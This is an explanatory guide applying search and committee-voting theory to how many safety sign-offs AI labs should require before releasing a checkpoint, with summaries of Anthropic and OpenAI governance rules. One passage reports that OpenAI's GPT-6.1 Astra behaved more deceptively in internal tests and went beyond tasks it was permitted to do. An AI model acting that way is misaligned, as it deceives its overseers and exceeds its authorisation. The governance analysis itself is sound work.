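# How many safety sign-offs to require when choosing which model checkpoint to release

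## Identify the decision and the people who must approve it

Release approval is the step at which an AI developer decides whether a trained model may go to users. Training usually produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, each slightly different from the last, and the developer can release the current one or wait for the next. In a large company, several people usually judge whether a version is good enough and safe enough to release. The number who must agree affects both how safe the released model is and how long everyone waits for it.

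Economists study a similar problem called committee search. A committee sees options one at a time and votes on whether to accept each one or keep looking, as when a hiring committee interviews applicants in turn. The theory can help determine how selective the committee should be and how many votes it should require, but some of its assumptions fit a model release badly. For example, in the standard theory each applicant is unrelated to the last, while the next version of a model is usually developed from the one the reviewers just rejected.

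### Checkpoints and release candidates

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps. Engineers save checkpoints throughout this process so that they can resume after a crash and test the model's progress. The model first learns to predict text in a long phase, then goes through shorter phases that teach it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out tasks. Engineers can also return to an earlier checkpoint and train it differently. Two checkpoints from the same run may therefore differ a lot in what they can do and what they refuse to do.

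A release candidate is a checkpoint that the developer submits to reviewers for a release decision, and most checkpoints never become one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for risks of severe harm, reviewers look at every frontier model the company plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only employees will use them, and small updates that unexpectedly make a model much more capable. OpenAI can also review a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before anyone outside the company has access.

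OpenAI also sends an existing model back to the reviewers if it significantly changes the terms of release, such as by letting customers fine-tune the model or publishing its weights, and the old safety reports no longer fit. The reviewers therefore judge a checkpoint together with a plan for who gets it and under what protections, and the same checkpoint may pass with one plan and fail with another. The testers don't always examine the version that users will get. To estimate what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, which it may have to build separately. The reviewers then have to combine a report on what the underlying model can do with one on how well the safeguards keep people from getting at those capabilities.

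For each candidate, the reviewers can release it, reject it and wait for the next, or release it with restrictions. For instance, they can limit it to customers whose identity the company has checked, or put it behind classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers).

OpenAI divides the options a little differently for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders that reviews candidates. The group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other terms of release or stronger protections. Unlike the waiting that search theory describes, a request for further evaluation keeps the same candidate and gathers better information about it. A rejection gives up the candidate for whatever training produces next. More tests help if the reviewers cannot tell whether the candidate is safe, but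 waste time if they already know it isn't. OpenAI also wants the group's demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so outright rejection is the most extreme response the company expects from it.

Release happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment to employees and external deployment, with a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage. A model that fails the review for external deployment may therefore already be in use inside the company. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards. A panel that votes only on releases leaves part of the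 choice to whoever decides whether training continues, because that decision also determines which later candidates will exist.

### Sign-offs, quotas and vetoes

A sign-off is a recorded approval from one reviewer or body that counts towards a required number, called the quota. A quota of q sign-offs from n reviewers is written q of n, so under 2 of 3, a candidate checkpoint is released once two of the three reviewers approve. Unanimity is a quota equal to the number of reviewers, and it gives each of them a veto, the power to stop a release alone. Under a lower quota, blocking a release takes n − q + 1 refusals, so any two reviewers can block under 2 of 3, and any three can under 5 of 7.

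Many people in a release process have influence but no sign-off. An adviser gives an opinion, which the decision maker may reject. An overseer who can reverse a release has more power than an adviser but less than someone with a veto, because the release goes ahead unless the overseer acts in time. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, with some embarrassment, but it cannot withdraw published weights.

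The default outcome is what happens if the deadline passes without enough approvals. Ordinarily the candidate is not released and the old model stays in service, but a rule can set either outcome as the default, and the choice matters a great deal when reviewers are unsure. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring alerts that go to the company's safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The teams must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the teams instead had to let the activity continue until they could prove a real violation, the same people with the same evidence would let far more through. When the default is no release, a high quota can cause deadlock, in which reviewers repeatedly fail to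 reach the quota although most of them would rather release something than nothing.

A false release happens when reviewers approve an unsafe checkpoint, and a false rejection happens when they refuse one that is safe enough. If reviewers don't change their behaviour, requiring more sign-offs makes false releases rarer and false rejections more common.

Both definitions presuppose a line between safe and unsafe, and companies draw more than one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. A candidate could be a false release under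 the stricter framework and an acceptable release under the other. If the panel has not agreed on a line before it votes, some of its disagreements will be about where the line should be.

Reviewers also need to know what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later get it to do, and reports that it has sometimes treated a model as past a danger threshold because it could not rule that out. This policy leads to some unnecessary safeguards, and perhaps some false rejections, but fewer false releases.

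A false rejection deprives users of the model's benefits for a while, and it may do more serious harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with the argument that if one developer paused for safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. On this view, a panel could make the world less safe by refusing a candidate. The argument depends heavily on what competitors do, and Anthropic grants that the situation has not yet arisen. Any developer in a race could also use the argument to justify almost any release, which is presumably why Anthropic asks for extra approvals when its own case relies on such reasoning.

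### Who approves at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires its main approvals for a document, not a model. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the dangers of its models, the protections in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then give final approval and decide any deployment plans that follow from the report. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards.

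The number of required approvals rises from two to four when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's own systems add relatively little danger, given the danger that other developers' systems pose anyway. The board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the report as well, and each of the four approvers has a veto.

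A count of 2 of 2 approvals, rising to 4 of 4, is incomplete because models also come out between reports. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, but doing so does not require approval by the board or the Trust. The Officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", which covers the individual release. So for a checkpoint that is ready between two reports, the only approval Anthropic clearly requires is the Officer's, unless the last report already led the CEO and the Officer to approve the plan.

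Someone must also decide whether marginal risk plays a "major role". Anthropic leaves judgement calls on interpreting the policy to the Officer, so one of the two ordinary approvers seems to decide whether two more are needed. An approver who expected the board to refuse would have a reason to rest the case on other grounds. This may never have mattered in practice, but a lab whose required number of sign-offs depends on such a judgement would do better to give that judgement to someone other than an ordinary approver.

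Outside reviewers at Anthropic comment but do not vote. The company must complete a full external review when a report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Trust can also request a review, and it has to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers for public commentary within 30 days and lets them publish criticism of the company. A harsh review might well make an approver reconsider, but it would not itself reduce the number of approvals already given.

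### Who approves at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets out who decides. On deployment governance, the newer Frontier Governance Framework refers back to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework but gave no date. It was still applying the framework in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* classified its Astra model as the first to reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

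According to that appendix, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each covered deployment and makes a recommendation. Leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so OpenAI sets no vote count even for the advisory body. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

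The process therefore requires one binding approval, with advice before it and a possible reversal after it. If the board learns of a decision before launch, it can block the release by reversing the decision, but the appendix does not require leadership to delay the launch until the board has reviewed it.

The advisory group does have some binding powers. It approves threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it has the final say in doubtful cases on whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI also records the group's reasoning and lets employees request a summary of its recommendation, which would make it awkward, though far from impossible, for a CEO to override a clear "no". The newest description does not obviously give the group more power. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the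 group and overseen by the board committee.

Beyond this procedure, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model while residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further protections bring the risk down. This commitment constrains leadership only to the extent that someone else judges what is acceptable, but under the appendix, leadership is responsible for accepting residual risk.

The two companies also treat marginal risk differently. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. These conditions concern the content of the decision, whereas Anthropic asks for a written analysis of the competition and adds two approvers. A careful lab would arguably want both, since the conditions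 need somebody to check them honestly and the approvers must be independent enough to refuse.

| Decision | Approvals that bind | Advice | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer (2 of 2) | Internal critics, usually outside experts | Receives notice, as does the Trust |
| Anthropic: the same, when marginal risk plays a major role | CEO, Officer, board and Trust (4 of 4) | The same | Must approve |
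| Anthropic: deployment between reports | Officer | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI: any deployment that the framework covers | CEO or designee (1 of 1) | Safety Advisory Group, sometimes outside experts | May reverse |

Neither company's document sets a quota below unanimity, such as three approvals out of five. The table lists the board and the Trust as one approver each, although both have several members, and Anthropic's policy does not specify the majority either body needs. A quota of 4 of 4 may therefore include two smaller votes with their own quotas.

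### Outside scrutiny and the White House Accord

The wording of these documents matters beyond the companies because new legislation increasingly relies on safety frameworks to hold developers to account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines what the frameworks commit each company to do. It assesses all twelve frameworks that companies published after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Go/no-go authority fits most naturally under governance. A lab that wants to use such an assessment to improve its sign-off rule should look at the individual criteria, because a weighted total can hide vagueness about who may refuse a release.

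On September 29, 2026, executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a further set of commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Amazon did not sign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control. First, the companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment. Second, an internal team is to check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board is to receive reports from all of them and make sure the company acts on those reports.

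The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

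None of the four layers, as Infosecurity Magazine describes them, includes the power to approve or block a release. The auditors audit the company's controls rather than the candidate checkpoint. A company could fully comply with the Accord and still let its CEO alone decide every release. The auditors' findings would usefully inform the approvers but would not add a binding approval.

Much the same is true of the outside researchers OpenAI has started to bring into its offices. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their assignments are to evaluate and report, and their access includes model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR, for example, will look at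 alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This gives outsiders access to checkpoints earlier than they would have in a review of the finished model. OpenAI presents the work as support for its commitments under the Accord.

### Three reviewers and one candidate at a time

The effect of a quota is easier to see in a case simpler than any real company. Suppose a lab has a panel of three reviewers, and a new release candidate arrives every month. Each reviewer studies the candidate and votes to approve it or to wait. The votes are simultaneous and count equally. If the approvals reach the quota, the lab releases the candidate and the search ends. Otherwise, the old model stays in service and the panel votes on a new candidate the next month. We assume at first that there is no deadline and that rejected candidates do not return. The lab fixes the terms of release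 before the vote, so a restricted release is treated as a candidate with a different release plan.

Each reviewer assigns the candidate a value, where zero is the value of never releasing anything new. A reviewer who believes the candidate is dangerous gives it a negative value. The three reviewers may disagree because they care about different things; perhaps one worries most about biological weapons and another about the patients who would benefit from a better medical assistant. Or they may want the same thing but interpret the test results differently.

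Delay makes a release less valuable. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a benefit's value that remains if it arrives one checkpoint later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a release worth 100 today is worth 90 if it comes one checkpoint later and 81 if it comes two checkpoints later. A reviewer's release standard is the lowest value at which he or she prefers release to waiting. It depends on the discount factor and on how good the later candidates are likely to be.

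We now assume that each of the three reviewers independently approves any given candidate with probability 0.6. If P is the probability that the panel releases a given candidate, the panel reviews an average of 1/P candidates, including the one it releases. With a discount factor of 0.9 per rejected candidate, a release keeps on average P / (1 − 0.9(1 − P)) of the value it would have had without the wait.

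| Quota | Chance of release per candidate (P) | Average candidates until release | Share of value left after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 | 1.1 | 99% |
| 2 of 3 | 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648 | 1.5 | 95% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 4.6 | 73% |

Requiring a second approval has little downside. Requiring a third triples the average wait, and approved candidates would have to be worth about 29 per cent more on average to make up for the delay. That is quite possible if the third reviewer catches dangerous candidates that the other two miss, since one false release could do more harm than years of waiting.

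The least realistic part of the example is the fixed 0.6 probability of approval. Real reviewers read many of the same test reports, so their votes will tend to agree, and a third required approval then adds less delay and less protection than the table shows. Reviewers also know the voting rule. A reviewer who expects the next candidate to need both colleagues' approval too has a reason to settle for this one, so the probability of approval changes with the number of approvals required.

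## Work out how good a checkpoint must be for one decision maker

The example with three reviewers took each reviewer's chance of approval as given, but real reviewers choose how demanding to be. The best choice is easiest to work out for one person who decides alone. Suppose a lab's CEO sees a new release candidate every month and learns its value x. The CEO can release it, which ends the search, or wait for the next one, and there is no deadline. Each candidate's value is independent of the earlier ones, and the CEO knows how often each value comes up but not which will come next.

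### The release standard

Let z be the value of waiting. Next month the CEO will face the same choice, between releasing the new candidate and waiting again. Since there is no deadline and the supply of candidates doesn't change, waiting will be worth z then too. Next month's choice is therefore worth x or z, whichever is larger. Today the CEO multiplies that by the discount factor d, which gives

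z = d·E[max(x, z)]

where E means the average over all the values the next candidate might have. The CEO should release a candidate if x is at least z, so z is the release standard. Border, in *Notes on Simple Job Search Models*, draws the value of accepting an offer as a rising line and the value of continuing as a flat one, because an offer the searcher turns down has no effect on later offers. The lines cross once, so the best rule has a single cutoff.

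The equation is easy to solve if values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With probability z, the next candidate falls below z and the CEO waits again, which is worth z. Otherwise the CEO releases a candidate worth (1 + z)/2 on average, so E[max(x, z)] = z² + (1 − z²)/2 = (1 + z²)/2. Substituting this into the equation gives a quadratic with the solution z = (1 − √(1 − d²))/d.

| Discount factor | Release standard | Average candidates until release | Average value of the released candidate |
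|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 7.6 | 0.93 |

The top row matches an example that Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman (2007), in *Search by Committee*, use as the benchmark for a single searcher.

Rewriting the equation as (1 − d)z = d·E[max(x − z, 0)] shows why impatience lowers the standard. The left side is what the CEO loses by delaying a benefit of z by a month. The right side is the discounted average gain from the next candidate possibly being better. At a discount factor of 0.9, both are about 0.06. At any given z, a less patient CEO loses more by waiting and gains less, so the two sides are equal at a lower z.

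The standard never falls below zero, the value of never releasing anything new, no matter how impatient the CEO is. Impatience can therefore justify releasing a mediocre checkpoint but not a harmful one, provided that x includes all of the harm.

The rule comes from *Economics of Information and Job Search* (McCall, 1970), which applied known results on when to stop a search to an unemployed worker who receives one job offer per period. The worker should accept the first offer above a critical number, which economists now call the reservation wage. In a more general version, the worker knows the wage but not how long the job will last, and should accept the first job whose expected discounted value is above a critical number. A CEO who has a candidate checkpoint's test results but doesn't know how long the model will stay in use can likewise treat x as an estimate.

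### What the discount factor stands for

Users lose benefits while they wait. If a model will be obsolete in a year whatever the lab does, a month's delay means they lose about a twelfth of its benefits. A rival may also launch something that makes the release pointless, and the project may end before the next checkpoint arrives. If these three effects are independent, multiplying their factors gives the discount factor. Suppose users lose 3 per cent of the benefits during a month's delay, a rival has a 4 per cent chance of making the release pointless, and the project has a 2 per cent chance of ending. The discount factor is then 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 0.91, and the standard is 0.65. These numbers are made up, and a CEO who writes down real ones has to justify each of them.

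Ordinary impatience makes little difference over a month. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year gives a monthly factor of 0.9975 and a standard of 0.93. With a monthly factor of 0.9, a benefit delayed by a year keeps only 28 per cent of its value. Only fast obsolescence, strong competition or a project that may not last could justify a factor that low.

How much a rival's launch matters depends on whose benefits the CEO counts. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release timelines as both prepared to go public. A lab that falls behind may lose a lot of revenue, but its users lose much less, since they can switch to the rival's model if it is about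 as good and as safe. A CEO who cares about users should therefore use a higher discount factor, and set a higher standard, than one who cares about sales.

Competition can also remove the danger from the calculation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it. Because the risk appears in every competitor's payoff, it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and even the risk of an enormous catastrophe deters no one. The result depends on the harm being the same whoever launches first, so it fails if the careful lab's model would be safer than its rival's, or if that lab's restraint would slow the rival down.

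### Whether to discount lasting harm

A candidate's value is its benefits minus its expected harm, and the equation discounts both at the same rate. That may be a mistake if the harm is lasting. At a monthly factor of 0.9, a death two years after release counts for 8 per cent of a death at launch. A harm that recurs every month forever counts as only ten months' worth, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Published weights can do lasting harm. When OpenAI delayed an open model in 2025, Sam Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

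In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that timing in itself has no moral importance. He examined six arguments for discounting and found that each rests on something only roughly correlated with time. Distant harms may be less likely, for instance because someone will have found a remedy by then, but then we should lower their probability, not their importance. Early benefits may be worth more because people can reinvest them, but this reasoning doesn't apply to deaths or birth defects. Setting aside money to compensate future victims costs less than compensating today's, but this is irrelevant if nobody will actually pay. On this view, the CEO may discount revenue heavily but has no reason to discount injuries.

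The main argument against unequal discount rates is that they lead to strange conclusions. *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* shows that if money loses value over time but lives saved do not, delay can improve every life-saving programme, as long as saving lives doesn't become much harder in the meantime. A planner could always invest the money to save more people next year, and the same argument for waiting would apply again then.

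A release decision can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a candidate offers benefits of 100 and expected harm of 95, and the CEO discounts only the benefits, by a factor of 0.9 per month. Releasing it today is worth 5. Today, the CEO sees releasing an identical candidate next month as a loss of 5, because the benefits shrink to 90 and the harm stays at 95. But next month the benefits will count as 100 again, and the CEO will want to release. The CEO's plans are inconsistent even though the candidates haven't changed.

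Refusing to discount harm at all also means that a small harm recurring forever has an infinite total, so no finite benefit could justify the release. Parfit responded to a related worry by arguing that we should limit the sacrifices we demand of people instead of pretending that later effects matter less. In practice, the total is usually finite. If the harm has a 2 per cent chance each month of stopping for good, perhaps because defences catch up, the expected total is 50 months' worth.

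Some philosophers defend discounting for time. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen argues from agent-relative reasons, such as the special concern people may have for those close to them. He also discusses Parfit's objection that such reasons don't extend to grave harms. Even if the defence succeeds, it has little bearing on a one-month wait, because the possible victims are mostly the same people either way.

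The two sides are easier to reconcile if the CEO separates real changes from impatience. If benefits will be smaller next month because a rival has launched, the CEO will still agree with that estimate next month, so there is no inconsistency. Such changes belong in the estimates of benefit and harm for each date. The chance that the project ends can reduce both equally, since a model that is never released neither helps nor hurts anyone. Any remaining pure impatience should be small, so applying it equally to both does little damage. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when to publish weights, partly follows this approach. It discounts benefits and harms at the same rate and subtracts a separate penalty for each year of delay.

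Discounting doesn't always favour an earlier release, either. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models when to launch AI far more capable than people, counting only the interests of those alive now. In the model, most of the benefit is centuries of extra life, while a failed launch would kill people at once. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year shrinks the distant benefit but barely reduces the weight of the immediate risk, so the best launch date moves later. If life after a successful launch would also be much better, impatience to reach it can move the date earlier again. The simple equation leaves this out because it treats x as fixed. A lower discount factor lowers the standard, but it may lower the value of the candidates even more.

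### A fixed cost for each review

Each review takes staff time and computing power, whatever the candidate is worth. If a review costs c, the standard becomes z = d·(E[max(x, z)] − c). With values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 0.05 lowers the standard from 0.63 to 0.53.

McCall began with a version that has no discounting. The searcher sets a standard z so that the average gain from one more offer x equals its cost c, which gives c = E[max(x − z, 0)]. For evenly spread values, z = 1 − √(2c), so a cost of 0.05 gives a standard of 0.68. If the cost is high enough, it is best not to search, which McCall used to explain why some discouraged workers stop looking for jobs. In our example, once a review costs more than 0.5, the value of an average candidate, a lab should stop reviewing candidates and keep its old model.

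A lab that finds a cheaper way to run equally good tests should therefore become more selective. Saving money by testing less thoroughly doesn't bring the same benefit, because the lab's estimates of x get worse.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

So far we have assumed that a rejected candidate is gone for good. This makes sense for job applicants, who may take another job, but a lab can store a checkpoint indefinitely. Under the original assumptions, being able to go back doesn't help. The standard is the same every month, so a candidate that fell short in March still falls short in June. McCall noted in a footnote that letting a searcher keep the best offer so far would not change the analysis, and Albrecht and colleagues confirm that a single searcher does no worse when returning to earlier candidates is ruled out.

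The option to return to a rejected checkpoint becomes valuable when the standard can fall or later candidates can get worse. For instance, the standard falls as a deadline approaches, and after a run of poor candidates, the CEO may decide that the early ones were better than they seemed. A lab should therefore keep its rejected checkpoints and their test reports. An old checkpoint may lose some of its value as newer models appear, so the CEO should re-estimate its value before releasing it.

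### Candidates that improve on average

Candidates that build on one another may get steadily better. Suppose their value rises by a fixed amount g each month. Waiting another month is worthwhile if d(x + g) exceeds x, so the CEO should release once x reaches dg/(1 − d). If g is 0.05, the standard is 0.45 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.95 at a factor of 0.95. At a factor of 0.99 it is 4.95, and a CEO who started from zero would wait more than eight years.

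That absurd wait comes from assuming that the lab can release only once. *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality* (Smith and Ulu, 2012) compares buyers who can buy a technology once with buyers who can upgrade. Buyers with one purchase may sensibly turn down a product that would more than repay its cost over its lifetime, because buying it rules out a better one. Buyers who can upgrade should take anything that pays for itself within the current period, because owning it doesn't put them at a disadvantage when the next version arrives. Most AI labs can replace models that run on their own servers, so they should accept smaller improvements than a one-time search would require. Publishing weights is closer to a single purchase, because a new version doesn't remove the old one from anybody's computer.

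The option to upgrade can also be a reason to wait. Smith and Ulu give an example with three periods and no discounting, which can be restated for monthly releases. Suppose the current model provides a benefit of 1 a month. This month's candidate would provide 2.8 a month but cost 3 to release. Next month's would provide 2 a month and the last month's 3, both with no release cost. If the lab can release only once, it should release now, for a total of 3 × 2.8 − 3 = 5.4, against 5 if it waits for either later candidate. If it can release repeatedly, it should skip this month's candidate and release the next two, for 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Releasing now and upgrading in the last month gives only 5.6. A lab therefore has less reason to make a difficult release today if it expects a safe successor soon that costs little to release.

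Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Delay reduces danger only if the lab uses the time for safety research, and nobody has measured how productive that research is. In Gan's main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements in place of measured data, halving the risk of catastrophe takes 2.9 months even with all the computing power devoted to safety. Gan also separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger that builds up every month a model is in use. A pause suspends the first danger, but the old model can still do harm while the CEO waits.

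Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon removes most of the risk and slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. The longest waits for safer candidates are justified at speeds between these extremes. The rule, which Bostrom credits to Binder, is to wait while the chance of success grows by a larger proportion than delay reduces the value of success. If a month's work raises that chance from 80 to 84 per cent, a proportional gain of 5 per cent, the CEO should wait at a monthly discount factor of 0.97 and release at 0.9. The rule assumes that failure only loses the benefits, so it favours release too much if failure would also destroy things people already have.

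### Candidates that become more capable and less safe

A newer checkpoint can be both better at its work and more dangerous. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the new model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). OpenAI decided not to release it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off but that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (TheWrap, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

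Jain's words suggest two ways to set the standard. One is a trade-off, in which the CEO subtracts expected harm from benefit and judges each checkpoint by the result. Suppose the benefits of successive checkpoints are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the expected harms are 0, 2, 8, 18 and 32. The net values are 40, 48, 52, 52 and 48, so they stop rising after the third checkpoint even though the benefits keep rising. At a discount factor of 0.9, the CEO should release the second checkpoint, and at 0.99 the third. A CEO who waited for the fifth would do better to go back and release the third, which is a good reason to have kept it.

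A safety bar rules out any candidate that fails it, however useful, and lowers the standard of usefulness that the others must meet. Suppose that each candidate has a 50 per cent chance of passing, regardless of how useful it is, and that the value of those that pass is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the CEO's standard for a safe candidate falls from 0.63 without the bar to 0.52 with it. If only one candidate in ten passes, the standard falls to 0.25. The CEO should hold the bar and settle for a less impressive model, because the next safe one may not come for a long time. In practice, there will be pressure to lower the bar for the most capable candidate instead.

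Faster progress can also be a reason for more caution. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly society should adopt a technology while still learning about its risks. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt it more slowly when that productivity grows faster. Their model covers whole industries, not individual releases, but a CEO faces much the same problem if checkpoints become more dangerous as they become more useful.

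### An unknown distribution of quality

So far we have assumed that the CEO knows how good candidates tend to be, which is unlikely for a new kind of model. McCall showed that searchers wait too long if they expect too much and stop too soon if they expect too little. Suppose the CEO thinks values run from 0 to 1, but they actually run from 0 to 0.8. At a discount factor of 0.9, the CEO sets a standard of 0.63 and reviews 4.6 candidates on average. With the right beliefs, the CEO would set a standard of 0.50 and review 2.7 on average. McCall's remedy is to revise both the beliefs and the standard after every offer.

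A CEO who has no idea what to expect can still follow a rule that guarantees a share of the best possible result. In *Robust Sequential Search*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020) study a searcher who can return to earlier options. By stopping at random, with a probability that rises with the value of the best option so far, the searcher can always secure at least a quarter of what someone with correct beliefs would expect to get. The share rises above two-thirds if the searcher already has something worth more than a sixth of the best possible option, as a lab with a useful model in service may well have. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk suggest their rule for a CEO who must convince directors with different beliefs, although a board might reasonably object to choosing a release partly at random.

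The secretary problem is a puzzle about a searcher who knows even less. A fixed number of applicants arrive in random order, and the employer can only rank each one against those already seen and can't return to anyone passed over. To have the best chance of hiring the best applicant, the employer should let about 37 per cent go by and then hire the first who is better than all of them. With twelve checkpoints, that means skipping four, and the chance of finding the best is about 40 per cent. The rule suits model releases badly because checkpoints that tend to improve don't arrive in random order, a lab can go back to earlier ones, and the second-best checkpoint is usually worth nearly as much as the best. Because the rule uses only rankings, it could also lead a lab to release the least dangerous of the twelve checkpoints even if all of them are unsafe.

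## Choose the number of sign-offs when reviewers have different priorities

A panel member should vote on the current candidate differently from a CEO who decides alone, because colleagues who may want something else will also judge the next one. Suppose a lab's three reviewers lead its work on misuse, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and the product. They draw the same conclusions from the same test reports, but they value the same candidate differently because they care about different things.

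### How each reviewer should vote

Albrecht and colleagues extended the single searcher's problem to a committee of n members with a quota of q. The members vote under the same rules as the three reviewers in the earlier example, and each knows what the candidate is worth to them. These values are independent across members and across candidates. The members share a discount factor d and cannot pay each other for votes.

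A reviewer's vote changes the outcome only when exactly q − 1 colleagues approve. The reviewer then chooses between the candidate, worth x, and another vote next month. If V is the expected value to a reviewer of facing next month's vote, waiting is worth d·V today. Each reviewer should therefore approve if x is at least the release standard, z = d·V. The colleagues' approval should not change this decision, because it reveals only their priorities.

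V depends in turn on how everyone votes. Let P be the chance that a candidate reaches the quota, and W the average value to a member of a candidate that does. Then V = P·W + (1 − P)·d·V, and substituting z = d·V gives

(1 − d)z = d·P·(W − z)

Like the CEO's equation, this one sets the loss from a month's delay equal to the discounted average gain from the next candidate. The CEO's gain could never be negative, because the CEO would refuse any candidate worth less than z, but a panel member may have to accept one. Albrecht and colleagues prove that exactly one standard solves the equation if the distribution of values is log-concave, as the uniform, normal and many other common distributions are.

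With three reviewers and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, we can use the number of approvals to calculate the average gain from releasing a checkpoint instead of waiting. On average, each reviewer who approves gains (1 − z)/2 from the release, and each one who refuses loses z/2.

| Approvals | Chance | Average gain per member if the lab releases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1 − z)³ | (1 − z)/2 |
| 2 | 3z(1 − z)² | (2/3 − z)/2 |
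| 1 | 3z²(1 − z) | (1/3 − z)/2 |

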